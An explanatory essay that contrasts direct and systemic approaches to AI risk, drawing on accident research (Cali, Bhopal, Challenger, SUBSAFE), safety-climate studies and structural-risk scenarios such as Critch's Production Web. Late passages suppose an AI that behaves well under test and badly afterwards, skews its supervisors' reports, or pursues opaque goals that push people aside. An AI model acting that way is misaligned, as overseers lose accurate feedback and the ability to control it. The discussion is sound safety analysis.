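# Direct and systemic approaches to reducing AI risk, and the choice between near-term gains and long-term safety

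## What separates a direct approach to AI risk from a systemic one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. People in the field who worry about catastrophe disagree about how to prevent it. Some take a *direct approach* and try to prevent a specific failure of an AI system through a short chain of cause and effect. Others take a *systemic approach* and work on the organisations, incentives, institutions and interactions that make failures likely or harmful. Researchers also disagree about whether to focus on today's AI systems or the far more capable ones that may follow, and whether progress on today's problems will help, delay or even harm safety later.

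*Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, a guide for people applying for research grants from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses AI-generated misinformation to illustrate both approaches. A researcher taking the direct approach might fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen data, so that its answers contain fewer falsehoods. A researcher taking the systemic approach might look for ways to help people trust legitimate digital content even while AI output often remains unreliable. The systemic project can succeed without changing the model, and its benefit extends to models that other people build.

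### Basic terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish it from catastrophic risk, which they define as harm to roughly a tenth or more of the world's population, with recovery still possible. Their examples of catastrophe include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Nobody could learn from the mistake after an existential catastrophe, so prevention has to work the first time. People disagree about how likely AI is to cause one. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, reported views across the whole spectrum, including some single-digit percentage estimates for the next century.

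*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or the property that this work aims to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, defines the property as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The report adds that these humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole.

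*General capabilities* are a model's broad competence at ordinary tasks, as opposed to its safety properties. Hendrycks and Mazeika give accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems as examples. They point out that an agent can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind. A more competent system may avoid more accidents, but it may also do more damage if its goals are bad or its user is malicious.

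The same authors offer a rough formula that helps to place the two approaches:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the terms interact. A chemical company can lower the risk of a leak by using less dangerous substances (hazard), building the plant far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). For AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika match each term to a line of research. Alignment makes the model less hazardous. Monitoring, which means watching for misuse or unexpected behaviour, reduces exposure. Robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. What they call systemic safety can act on all three terms. Researchers can therefore usually say which term a direct project lowers and which hazard it addresses. They often cannot do this for a systemic project, which makes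 its benefit harder to measure even when it is large.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

"Systemic" has at least three meanings in this literature, so two people who favour "systemic work" may have quite different projects in mind.

Some writers use "systemic" to refer to the conditions that lead to a failure. One is *safety culture*, the attitudes and habits of an organisation or field towards safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika also list competition, pressure to be productive, the staff and computing power available to a safety team, the cost of adding safety features, and whether a field rewards people for safety work. Each is a *contributing factor*, a condition that makes an accident more likely without being its single cause. Suppose two companies are racing to release a product and each cuts a month of testing. An engineer can repair a flaw in the model that the extra month would have caught,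 but the pressure to cut testing remains and will affect the next model too.

Others use "systemic risk" to mean harm that emerges when many AI systems interact with society. Grey and Segerie include concentration of power, mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge, and stress that no single AI system has to behave badly to cause such harm. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" in much the same way, for risks that come from changes in human behaviour, organisations or social structures. Their two main cases are disruption of the labour market and the loss of human autonomy, for instance when reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking. Many writers use the term *structural risk* for risk that arises, even without accidents or misuse, from how AI changes the circumstances of people and institutions.

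These two usages differ on competition between developers. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat it as a central systemic factor. Grey and Segerie place it outside their systemic category, among "risk amplifiers" such as corporate indifference and coordination failures, because it makes every kind of risk worse.

A third group uses "systemic" to mean defences outside the model, which is the main sense in the British grants programme. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants published by AISI and the UK's public research funder, UKRI, describes systemic safety as the attempt to safeguard societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of AI deployment. It contrasts this with "model safety", which covers testing a model for harmful capabilities and limiting them by technical means. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* applies the contrast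 to cyberattacks, where one team tests how well a model can support an attack and another examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is and how to make it less so. Bengio and colleagues discuss such defences as *resilience*, the ability of societal systems to absorb shocks, adapt to them and recover. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can stop dangerous sequences before anyone makes them, and keeping offline backups of computer systems.

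Real programmes mix the three. The institute's example projects include better pricing of AI risk by insurers, which would change developers' incentives; tests of whether AI agents collude with one another, which concern emergent harm; and AI tools for screening DNA orders. The differences still matter when someone claims that a measure works. A better safety culture in one laboratory will not prevent job losses caused by a well-behaved model. DNA screening may protect the public from a careless laboratory's product without making the laboratory more careful.

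The EU AI Act, whose wording *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, reserve the term for risks that do not come directly from capabilities, and they warn readers about the difference.

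The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 lists four systemic risks, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. A company that trains its model to refuse help with biological weapons is therefore doing direct work on a legally "systemic" risk. The paper criticises the legal category as too narrow. The EU AI Act implies that only the most advanced models can create systemic risk, so a model may leave the category when a newer one overtakes it, even though its dangers and uses have not changed. Some harms to democratic debate may also never appear in market figures.

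### Two separate axes

Nothing in any of these meanings makes systemic work long-term. The distinction between direct and systemic concerns where an intervention acts. The distinction between near-term and long-term concerns time, and it too needs some unpacking. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI ethics and policy were running four things together under those labels:

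- the capabilities of the AI in question, from current systems to much more advanced ones;
- the impacts, from immediate effects on society to effects far in the future;
- the certainty of the problem, from well understood to speculative;
- its extremity, meaning how large a harm must be before a researcher gives it priority.

A present-day capability can have a long-term impact. For example, an algorithm already in use might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research roughly in this area and argued that the crude split between near-term and long-term had led researchers to neglect it. They also treated each dimension as a spectrum, so any two-column table simplifies their view.

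Of the four, capability is the most useful for choosing between near-term gains and long-term safety. It separates projects about AI as it is now and will be within a few years from projects about much more advanced AI. Combining this distinction with the place of intervention gives four categories, and there are real projects in each.

One example of direct, near-term work is anomaly detection, the attempt to make a model recognise inputs or behaviour outside its normal range. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich published a method called Outlier Exposure, which trains a model on out-of-place examples so that it learns to flag unfamiliar ones. Other direct work concerns far more capable AI. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, analyses mathematically when a robot would have reason to let a person switch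 it off.

TRACTOR, a project that Bengio and colleagues describe, takes a systemic approach. The US defence research agency DARPA funds it to translate software from the programming language C into Rust, with the aim of removing a class of memory errors that attackers exploit with or without AI. A research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford takes a systemic approach to long-term risk. It covers the effects of transformative AI on international security, races between developers and the distribution of power, and Prunkl and Whittlestone cite it for its explicit focus on extreme risks.

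| | AI of today and the next few years | Much more advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Outlier Exposure: train a model to flag unfamiliar inputs | *The Off-Switch Game*: work out when a robot would accept being switched off |
| **Systemic** | TRACTOR: remove weaknesses from the software that attackers target | Future of Humanity Institute agenda: study how states and companies could handle transformative AI |

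The British grants are the clearest evidence that a systemic approach to AI risk need not be a long-term one. UK Research and Innovation and the AI Security Institute asked for research on how frontier AI, the most capable systems available, could strain society over the next two to five years. The institute told applicants it was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to develop.

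A project's place in the table also does not show why someone chose it. Hendrycks and Mazeika value anomaly detection partly because it could one day help people notice a deceptive AI system. That depends on whether today's methods will still work on very different systems, and a good result on current models is not enough to show that they will.

### How the distinction developed

The idea behind the systemic approach is older than AI safety. Researchers who studied accidents in hazardous industries came to doubt that one root cause could explain how complex systems fail, and they began to ask how several conditions had combined. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite works from this tradition, including *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a short treatise by the physician Richard Cook.

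Their 2022 paper presented the argument to machine-learning researchers. It criticized the expectation that researchers should briefly explain which failure each safety project prevents. "It is simplistic to require that all work demonstrate that it reduces risks directly," they wrote. They asked researchers to also consider how their work affects contributing factors, and they kept alignment, monitoring and robustness among their priorities. Hendrycks and a co-author made a longer case that year in a series of online posts for the AI safety community, presenting their programme as a complement to existing approaches.

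At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced government grants of up to £8.5 million in total for research on systemic AI safety, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, from the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), argues that risk depends on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate as well as on the models, and that research should start before more advanced models arrive. The institute's guide for applicants explicitly links the programme to accident research by naming safety science within engineering as a related field.

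*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a 2025 system-safety response to the first International AI Safety Report (January 2025), credits the report with drawing attention to competitive pressure and to the gap between what companies and governments know about AI systems. It criticises the report for listing risks without asking how complete the list is or how the contributors decided what to include. In the report's 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that risks emerge from a model's interactions with people, organisations and institutions, and they devote a section to resilience. They found little concrete evidence of how well resilience measures work against AI-related harm, and the examples in their table draw on earlier hazards that did not involve AI.

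## Why do safety engineers look beyond the part that failed?

Investigators long explained an accident as a chain of events. For example, a valve sticks, a tank overheats, an operator misreads a gauge and the tank bursts. Engineers who think this way try to break the chain by making each part more reliable or by adding a backup, so that two things have to go wrong at once. Their formal tools include fault trees, which work backwards from a loss to the events that could have caused it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure.

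In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts that these tools work well for fairly simple systems whose physical parts break. She argues that they mislead investigators when the system includes software, managers and regulators. One reason is that an investigator can always ask what led to the earliest event in a chain of events, so the "root cause" is just the event at which the investigator stopped asking.

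Leveson illustrates this with an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to fly an approach called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different radio beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations for how the typed letter led to the turn. The captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot. The pilot did not verify how the change affected the flight path. The printed chart and the computer used different codes for the same beacon. The computer did not warn that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest. The airline had not trained its crews about duplicate codes, the chart's publisher had not told airlines about the mismatch, and no international standard covered such databases. An investigator looking for someone to blame could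 stop at the pilot, but preventing another crash requires considering all seven explanations, because disciplining the pilot would not fix the mismatched codes that other crews still face.

Leveson finds the same problem in accounts of the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. A worker washing out pipes left out a disk that should have blocked the flow. By then the company and its Indian subsidiary had shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut the workforce, and a similar but less catastrophic leak had occurred the year before. Leveson concludes that if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would have set off an accident. Her conclusion can't be tested, and many plants cut costs without killing anyone. But she explains why replacing the worker would not have made the plant safe.

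She borrows a general explanation from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. People under pressure to save time and money adjust how they work, and each adjustment looks sensible to the person who makes it. Over the years, the adjustments make the organisation less safe, until an ordinary slip is enough to cause an accident. His explanation also casts doubt on the common finding that operator error causes 70 to 80 per cent of accidents. Working practice nearly always departs from the written instructions, so an investigator can nearly always find a rule that somebody broke.

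### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term *system accident* for a loss that arises from the way components interact, even if none of them fails. Leveson's clearest example is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. A sensor happened to report low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer did as its programmers had intended and held the water at that low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the air.

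More reliable parts would not have prevented this, since every part met its specification. Leveson therefore distinguishes reliability from safety. A valve is reliable if it is likely to do what its specification requires, which an engineer can test on a bench. Whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. This makes safety an *emergent property*, a property of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact. Leveson adds that most accidents involving software also come from interactions rather than a failed part, because the program usually does what its engineers intended.

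Extra safety equipment can make matters worse. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could cover for the other. Every software problem in flight testing came from the code that managed the switch between them, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Perrow and researchers who study unusually reliable organisations agree that accidents emerge from complexity, but they disagree about whether added controls reduce the danger or merely add complexity. Leveson argues that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Better still, they can redesign the system to remove the hazard, which lowers both risk and complexity.

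Nancy Leveson's method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that come just before them. They then list the constraints that would keep the system out of those states, and map who or what enforces each constraint and what feedback the enforcer receives. An accident means that some constraint failed, and investigators ask why at every level of control.

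The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. The safety constraint was that hot gas must not escape through a joint in the booster rocket, and a rubber ring was supposed to enforce it. Leveson starts with that ring, then asks why NASA had chosen the design, what happened to the evidence of damaged rings from earlier flights, why engineers' worries about cold weather did not stop the launch, and how the reviews before each flight dealt with unresolved concerns. The analysis still includes the failed part, which someone has to redesign.

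### Contributing factors and the risk equation

Besides contributing factors such as competition and safety culture, Hendrycks and Mazeika list several that come from industrial experience. Operators who hear too many false alarms begin to ignore real ones. Companies reduce inspections and preventive maintenance. Leaders may lack the awareness or prudence to recognise a danger, a factor Hendrycks and Mazeika call "leadership epistemics". Public pressure and regulation can counteract these factors.

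Their risk equation, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, shows how such factors increase risk. One of their examples is a company that shares sensitive data with outside suppliers and fears a leak. It can choose more trustworthy suppliers (hazard), keep them out of the rooms where it stores the data (exposure) and encrypt the data (vulnerability). These are all direct measures. Suppose the company is rushing to launch a product. A manager signs up a supplier without checking it, which raises the hazard. Security staff have seen so many false alerts that they overlook a supplier's visit to the wrong room, which raises exposure. Engineers leave encryption off because it slows the product down, which raises vulnerability. The company officially still has all three safeguards, but its working conditions have weakened each one, and if the terms multiply, the combined effect is larger than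 any single lapse suggests.

Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the equation by dividing the result by the *ability to cope*, meaning the ability to recover from an accident. A company with a good response plan loses less from the same leak. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the equation would give an infinite risk. This reflects why prevention matters so much, but it also means the equation can't rank projects aimed at preventing extinction, because two of them would receive the same infinite score even if one were far more useful.

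For such cases they recommend counting "nines of reliability". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, it has *k* nines, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time has four. Each additional nine divides the chance of failure by ten. If the chance of a permanent catastrophe were a constant 1 per cent a year, it would take about a hundred years to happen on average; at 0.1 per cent, it would take about a thousand. Most products eventually become reliable enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that systems capable of causing an existential catastrophe never do, so additional nines remain valuable.

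Nobody can measure *p* for an event that has never happened. Leveson developed STAMP partly because she doubts that analysts can know such probabilities at all. Analysts using STAMP look for possible routes to a loss without having to estimate how likely each one is. The nines are best read as the level of reliability needed.

The same framework also changes how a direct project looks. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply it to anomaly detection. A good detector warns operators about a particular danger and can trigger a safe shutdown, which are direct benefits. It can also reduce false alarms, make inspections cheaper and lower the cost of including safety features in the next system. A researcher who had to name one failure that the detector prevents would leave out those further benefits. (The authors later build such questions into a form for researchers, the X-Risk Sheet.)

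### Evidence from ordinary workplaces

Leveson and others call safety culture and management commitment the most important factors in accidents. Psychologists have tested a version of that claim with questionnaires about *safety climate*, which is how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Climate is easier to measure than culture, and researchers can compare the answers with injury records.

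*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) reports two correlations from a 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke, which pooled the results of earlier studies. In studies that measured safety climate first and counted injuries afterwards, the correlation was −0.33, meaning that workplaces or workers with better scores had fewer injuries. In studies that counted past injuries and then asked about climate, it was −0.22. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so climate accounted statistically for about 11 per cent of the variation in later injuries, which is useful for a questionnaire but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

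Beus and colleagues then challenged the usual reading of such numbers, that a poor safety climate leads to injuries. After an injury, employees may see their workplace as dangerous and rate its safety climate lower, so a study that counts past injuries may be measuring the effect of injuries on climate. Clarke had also combined individuals' perceptions with the shared perceptions of groups. When Beus and colleagues separated the two, they found that injuries predicted a group's climate better than the group's climate predicted injuries. A better climate may still prevent injuries, since each can affect the other, but a simple correlation overstates the case for improving climate.

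The questionnaires also introduced error. Some asked how dangerous the job was, which inflated the link between safety climate and injuries, because a firefighter will report danger however careful the fire service is. Leaving out important parts of safety climate weakened the link, as did counting injuries over longer periods. Of the specific dimensions the team examined, employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most robustly. That fits Leveson's claim about management, though these accidents were much milder than the ones she studies.

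Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, studied safe behaviour as well as accidents. Employees' knowledge of safety and their motivation to work safely were most strongly linked to safe behaviour, followed closely by safety climate. A company therefore has reason both to train its employees and to change the conditions they work in.

Unreported injuries probably make the evidence for the systemic view look weaker than it is. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that employees leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline. If employees at the worst workplaces are the most afraid to report, those workplaces look safer than they are, and the link between safety climate and injuries is stronger than the records show.

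Applying findings about worker injuries to catastrophes is a larger step, because these studies count events as minor as slips and trips, and a refinery can have few of those while its risk of an explosion grows. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson writes that companies often collect plenty of data on occupational injuries because governments require it, but much less on the safety of the engineering. She cites a comparison by Kjellan of safe and unsafe companies matched on other characteristics. Top management's concern for safety distinguished the two groups best, followed by a good system for recording and using safety information.

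### The submarine programme

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is closer to the problem of preventing a rare disaster. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. A court of inquiry concluded that a defective pipe joint had let seawater into the engine room. The spray caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and ice in the air system prevented the crew from surfacing.

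The investigators looked beyond the joint. During *Thresher*'s last period in the shipyard, inspectors had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints and found that 14 per cent were substandard, which suggested that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The inspectors had been told not to delay the submarine, and the Navy let it sail. The investigators also found poor specifications, poor maintenance practices and missing work records.

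The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss. The programme aims to keep the hull watertight and to ensure that a submarine can recover from flooding. Staff must document critical work and sign for it, and independent checks and audits follow. Anyone who finds a significant breach of the requirements must send headquarters an initial report within 24 hours. Staff can use records to trace a piece of metal back to the quarry, according to *USS Thresher* (2023), an article from NAVSEA, the naval command that oversees the programme. Leveson also credits a habit that SUBSAFE staff call "chronic uneasiness", and a management structure that divides authority so that no one person can decide to compromise safety.

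Submarine losses fell sharply after SUBSAFE began. NAVSEA counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963; Leveson counts 15, or about one every three years. The Navy has lost one since, *Scorpion* in 1968, and SUBSAFE had not certified it. The early decades exaggerate the contrast because they include primitive submarines and two world wars. Only three of the losses on Leveson's list came after 1945, about one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines in the sixty years after *Thresher*, so the improvement is still large.

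It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from better organisation, because direct technical fixes arrived together with the audits and the new culture. The Navy changed the emergency system for surfacing and gave crews a central panel from which to close valves remotely. Submarine design also kept changing, and there was no comparison fleet without SUBSAFE.

The loss of *Scorpion* is weaker evidence of the dangers of rushing than it first appears. Kroll and colleagues use it as an example because the Navy, under Cold War pressure, had shortened the submarine's overhaul and postponed its SUBSAFE inspections. But NAVSEA lists the cause as unknown, and Leveson thinks the most likely cause is that one of the submarine's own torpedoes exploded. SUBSAFE does not cover weapons safety, so if Leveson is right, full certification might not have saved the vessel.

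Leveson concludes from the programme that it is wrong to think accidents are inevitable in complex systems. She also believes that most of its components could work in commercial companies, and notes that many of the 40,000 people in the submarine safety programme are private contractors. SUBSAFE is strict because it is narrow, and that narrowness may be difficult to copy. It leaves fire, reactor safety and ordinary workplace injuries to other programmes, and everyone knows which two things it protects. People who worry about AI do not agree on two comparable things to protect.

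### From old disasters to AI companies

Kroll and colleagues argued in July 2026 that the organisations building AI are repeating conditions seen in earlier disasters. Their title refers to the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories. A model can score highly on it and still cause harm where people use it. The table shows the six conditions they identify.

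| Condition | An earlier disaster, as they interpret it | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | *Challenger*: managers launched in the cold despite engineers' warnings | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX: business pressure suppressed safety work on a new subsystem | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch |
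| Permanent rush | *Scorpion*: the Navy cut an overhaul short | Companies speak of a race and release trial versions as infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank: an internal test revealed a weakness, and staff changed the model's assumptions | Companies sideline research on harms or pass it through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe parts mistaken for a safe system | Chernobyl: parts working as designers had imagined interacted dangerously | Developers rely on filters and on models that check other models |
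| Responsibility passed down | Air France 447: the pilots took the blame for a failure between people and automation | Companies add a human supervisor, who then carries the liability |

Some of their cases already involve AI. One health-care model selected patients for extra help, using past spending to estimate how ill each person was. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but didn't foresee that using spending as the measure would introduce it. As with the English reactor, the software followed a specification that was wrong for the conditions in which it was used.

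In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. People who supervise automation without controlling it tend to lose concentration, so the driver was a poor last defence. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails.

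Safety engineers are also wary of quick organisational remedies. A company can appoint an official critic and then ignore the criticism. Experiments on team decisions have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a formality. A critic matters only if the company decides beforehand that certain objections will stop a launch. Documents describing a model's data and limits can also become a formality.

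Their best example of such a commitment comes from the software industry. Under *site reliability engineering*, a company's leaders decide in advance how much disruption to a service they will allow, which is called an error budget. Once a team has used up its error budget, it delays new features. Leaders can usually overrule the delay, but the practice deliberately makes that difficult. It works partly because disruption loses the company money, and it accepts some failure as normal. Neither condition holds for a hazard that would fall mostly on outsiders and could happen only once. Kroll and colleagues conclude that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside forces such as regulation have to supply the commitment.

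Rushing and suppressed warnings preceded several disasters, but the history doesn't show how often companies do the same without a disaster, because official inquiries rarely examine successful companies. Comparisons such as Kjellan's are more informative for that reason, but nobody has a set of AI catastrophes on which to repeat them. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that little research tests whether the new forms of AI documentation make anyone safer.

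### How far the analogy holds

Kroll and colleagues and Hendrycks and Mazeika start from much the same theory but reach opposite views about existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika use system safety to think about it. Kroll and colleagues reject the existential-risk framing because they believe talk of hypothetical future inventions distracts people from how risk arises in real systems. They also doubt that surprising behaviour in AI is evidence of anything fundamentally new, since ordinary software has always surprised its makers.

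System safety does not settle this disagreement, because an analyst begins by defining the losses to avoid, and human extinction can be one of them. Kroll and colleagues want the choice of losses to be open to democratic discussion. Their stronger point is that analysts need a real system to examine, with known operators, incentives and controls. The further off an AI system is, the fewer of these details anyone can describe.

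A more serious difficulty is that engineers learned much of what they know from repeated accidents, and an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. Leveson gives the example of high-pressure steam engines in the early nineteenth century, whose boilers exploded repeatedly. Early safety devices did not help, because engineers did not understand corrosion or how pressure built up. Accident rates fell only well after the middle of the century, once the science had improved. SUBSAFE itself followed at least 15 losses.

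Leveson anticipated part of this objection without discussing AI. As single accidents become more destructive, she wrote, engineers must put more effort into preventing the first one. STAMP is meant to find hazards before a system operates. Organisations can also learn from near misses. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 began when a relief valve stuck open. Leveson reports that eleven valves of that type had stuck open at other plants in the previous nine years, and that a very similar sequence of events had occurred a year earlier. The firm that engineered the plant had no formal procedure for analysing such problems. The industry already had the information it needed to act before the accident. Kroll and colleagues add that a team can rehearse failure by assuming that its project has failed and working out why, or by deliberately introducing faults to see whether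 the system recovers.

This reply is reasonable, but it depends on small failures resembling the large one. A valve that sticks at one plant is a fair guide to the same valve at another, but a mistake by a current AI system may be a poor guide to a much more capable successor. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves warn that models can behave in unexpected and qualitatively different ways as they become more competent. The nuclear example also complicates the reply, because the industry had nine years of warnings but created a body to share and review them only after the accident.

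The other main objection is that the parts of a reactor do not pursue goals. A corroded pipe does not hide its corrosion from an inspector, but a sufficiently capable AI system with harmful goals might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. System theorists can answer that their systems have always included people, who have goals and sometimes hide things. Leveson warns that organisations may improve conditions before an audit and let them slip immediately afterwards. Hendrycks and Mazeika include deliberate threats in their vocabulary and recommend principles that work against a dishonest agent. *Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access its task requires, so an agent with no access to a company's payroll cannot alter it, whatever its goals. *Separation of duties* means that no agent can misuse the system alone.

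But much of the advice about safety culture assumes good faith. Leveson wants audits to be cooperative and free of punishment because she thinks most people do not want to hurt others. Kroll and colleagues make a similar assumption about the people who operate and manage systems. This assumption is reasonable for submarine crews and nuclear engineers, but not for an AI system whose goals are unknown.

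In Leveson's theory, whoever controls a process also needs an accurate picture of it, kept up to date by reliable feedback. If an AI system understands its situation better than its supervisors do, or can influence the reports they receive, even a careful organisation may be enforcing its constraints based on a wrong picture. Better management alone cannot correct that, because the supervisors would need technical means of finding out what the system is doing and why. In such cases the systemic approach depends on direct work.

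## Could AI systems that each behave well still add up to a catastrophe?

Some researchers argue that people could lose control of their future even if direct work succeeds and every AI system does what its owner asks. They point to competition between owners and to the way AI changes what companies and governments need from ordinary people. If they are right, reducing the risk requires work on the economy and politics around AI as well as on making each system safe. Critics reply that an AI system that truly served its owner would warn of such an outcome and help prevent it.

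### Structural risk

Writers on AI policy often divide the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set the snow moving. They proposed also taking a structural perspective, by examining how AI changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how those incentives change what people do with AI.

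One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a set of mostly defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as their designers intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example gives a test for structural risk, which is whether the danger would have been much the same if a more careful person had been in charge at one point.

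AI systems that behave well could still undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends partly on a state being able to retaliate after it is hit. If AI became so good at analysing sensor data that one state could track another's missile submarines, the second state would fear losing its ability to retaliate. In a crisis, it would then have a reason to strike first. The AI would have analysed the data correctly, and the war might not involve AI. This is the clearest case of well-behaved systems contributing to a catastrophe, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe say its plausibility remains to be seen.

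Incentives can also turn a safe design into a dangerous one. When Uber's test car killed a person in 2018, it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, according to later investigations described by Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but improving it would not have removed that pressure.

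Calling such decisions "structural" can make it sound as if nobody was responsible for them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Someone at Uber did disable the brake, and according to the structural explanation, another team under the same pressure might have done so too.

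### Competition among automated companies

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how such pressure could lead to human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors share the world. A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off hurries to catch up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

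His main story, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another. They pay their former employees generously and sell people plentiful goods at very low prices. Because the companies deal in digital currencies, regulators lose the records they need to track them. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and the companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

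Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand regular reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. The ending stays the same because competition corrects every departure from the path. For example, a company that keeps people involved in slow decisions loses business to a faster one.

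Critch also imagines two countries whose AI systems watch for an attack and respond with total retaliation. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. It makes little difference whether the system retaliates by itself or misinforms human officers who have orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but so would a way to de-escalate. Critch regards the policy of deterring threats with threats as an essential part of the cause.

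Critch therefore suggests two kinds of remedy for the Production Web. Developers can give every system a strong preference against pushing people aside, or society can reduce the competitive pressure and set up more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

The Production Web is weaker evidence for Critch's view than it seems, because its AI systems do not clearly behave well. Critch writes that the companies' real objectives are opaque sets of parameters, which training had shaped to produce good business results. Critics recognised this as ordinary misalignment. They argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, but would still pay them and would not destroy their drinking water. Competition explains why the companies produce a great deal, but not why people stop receiving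 the output.

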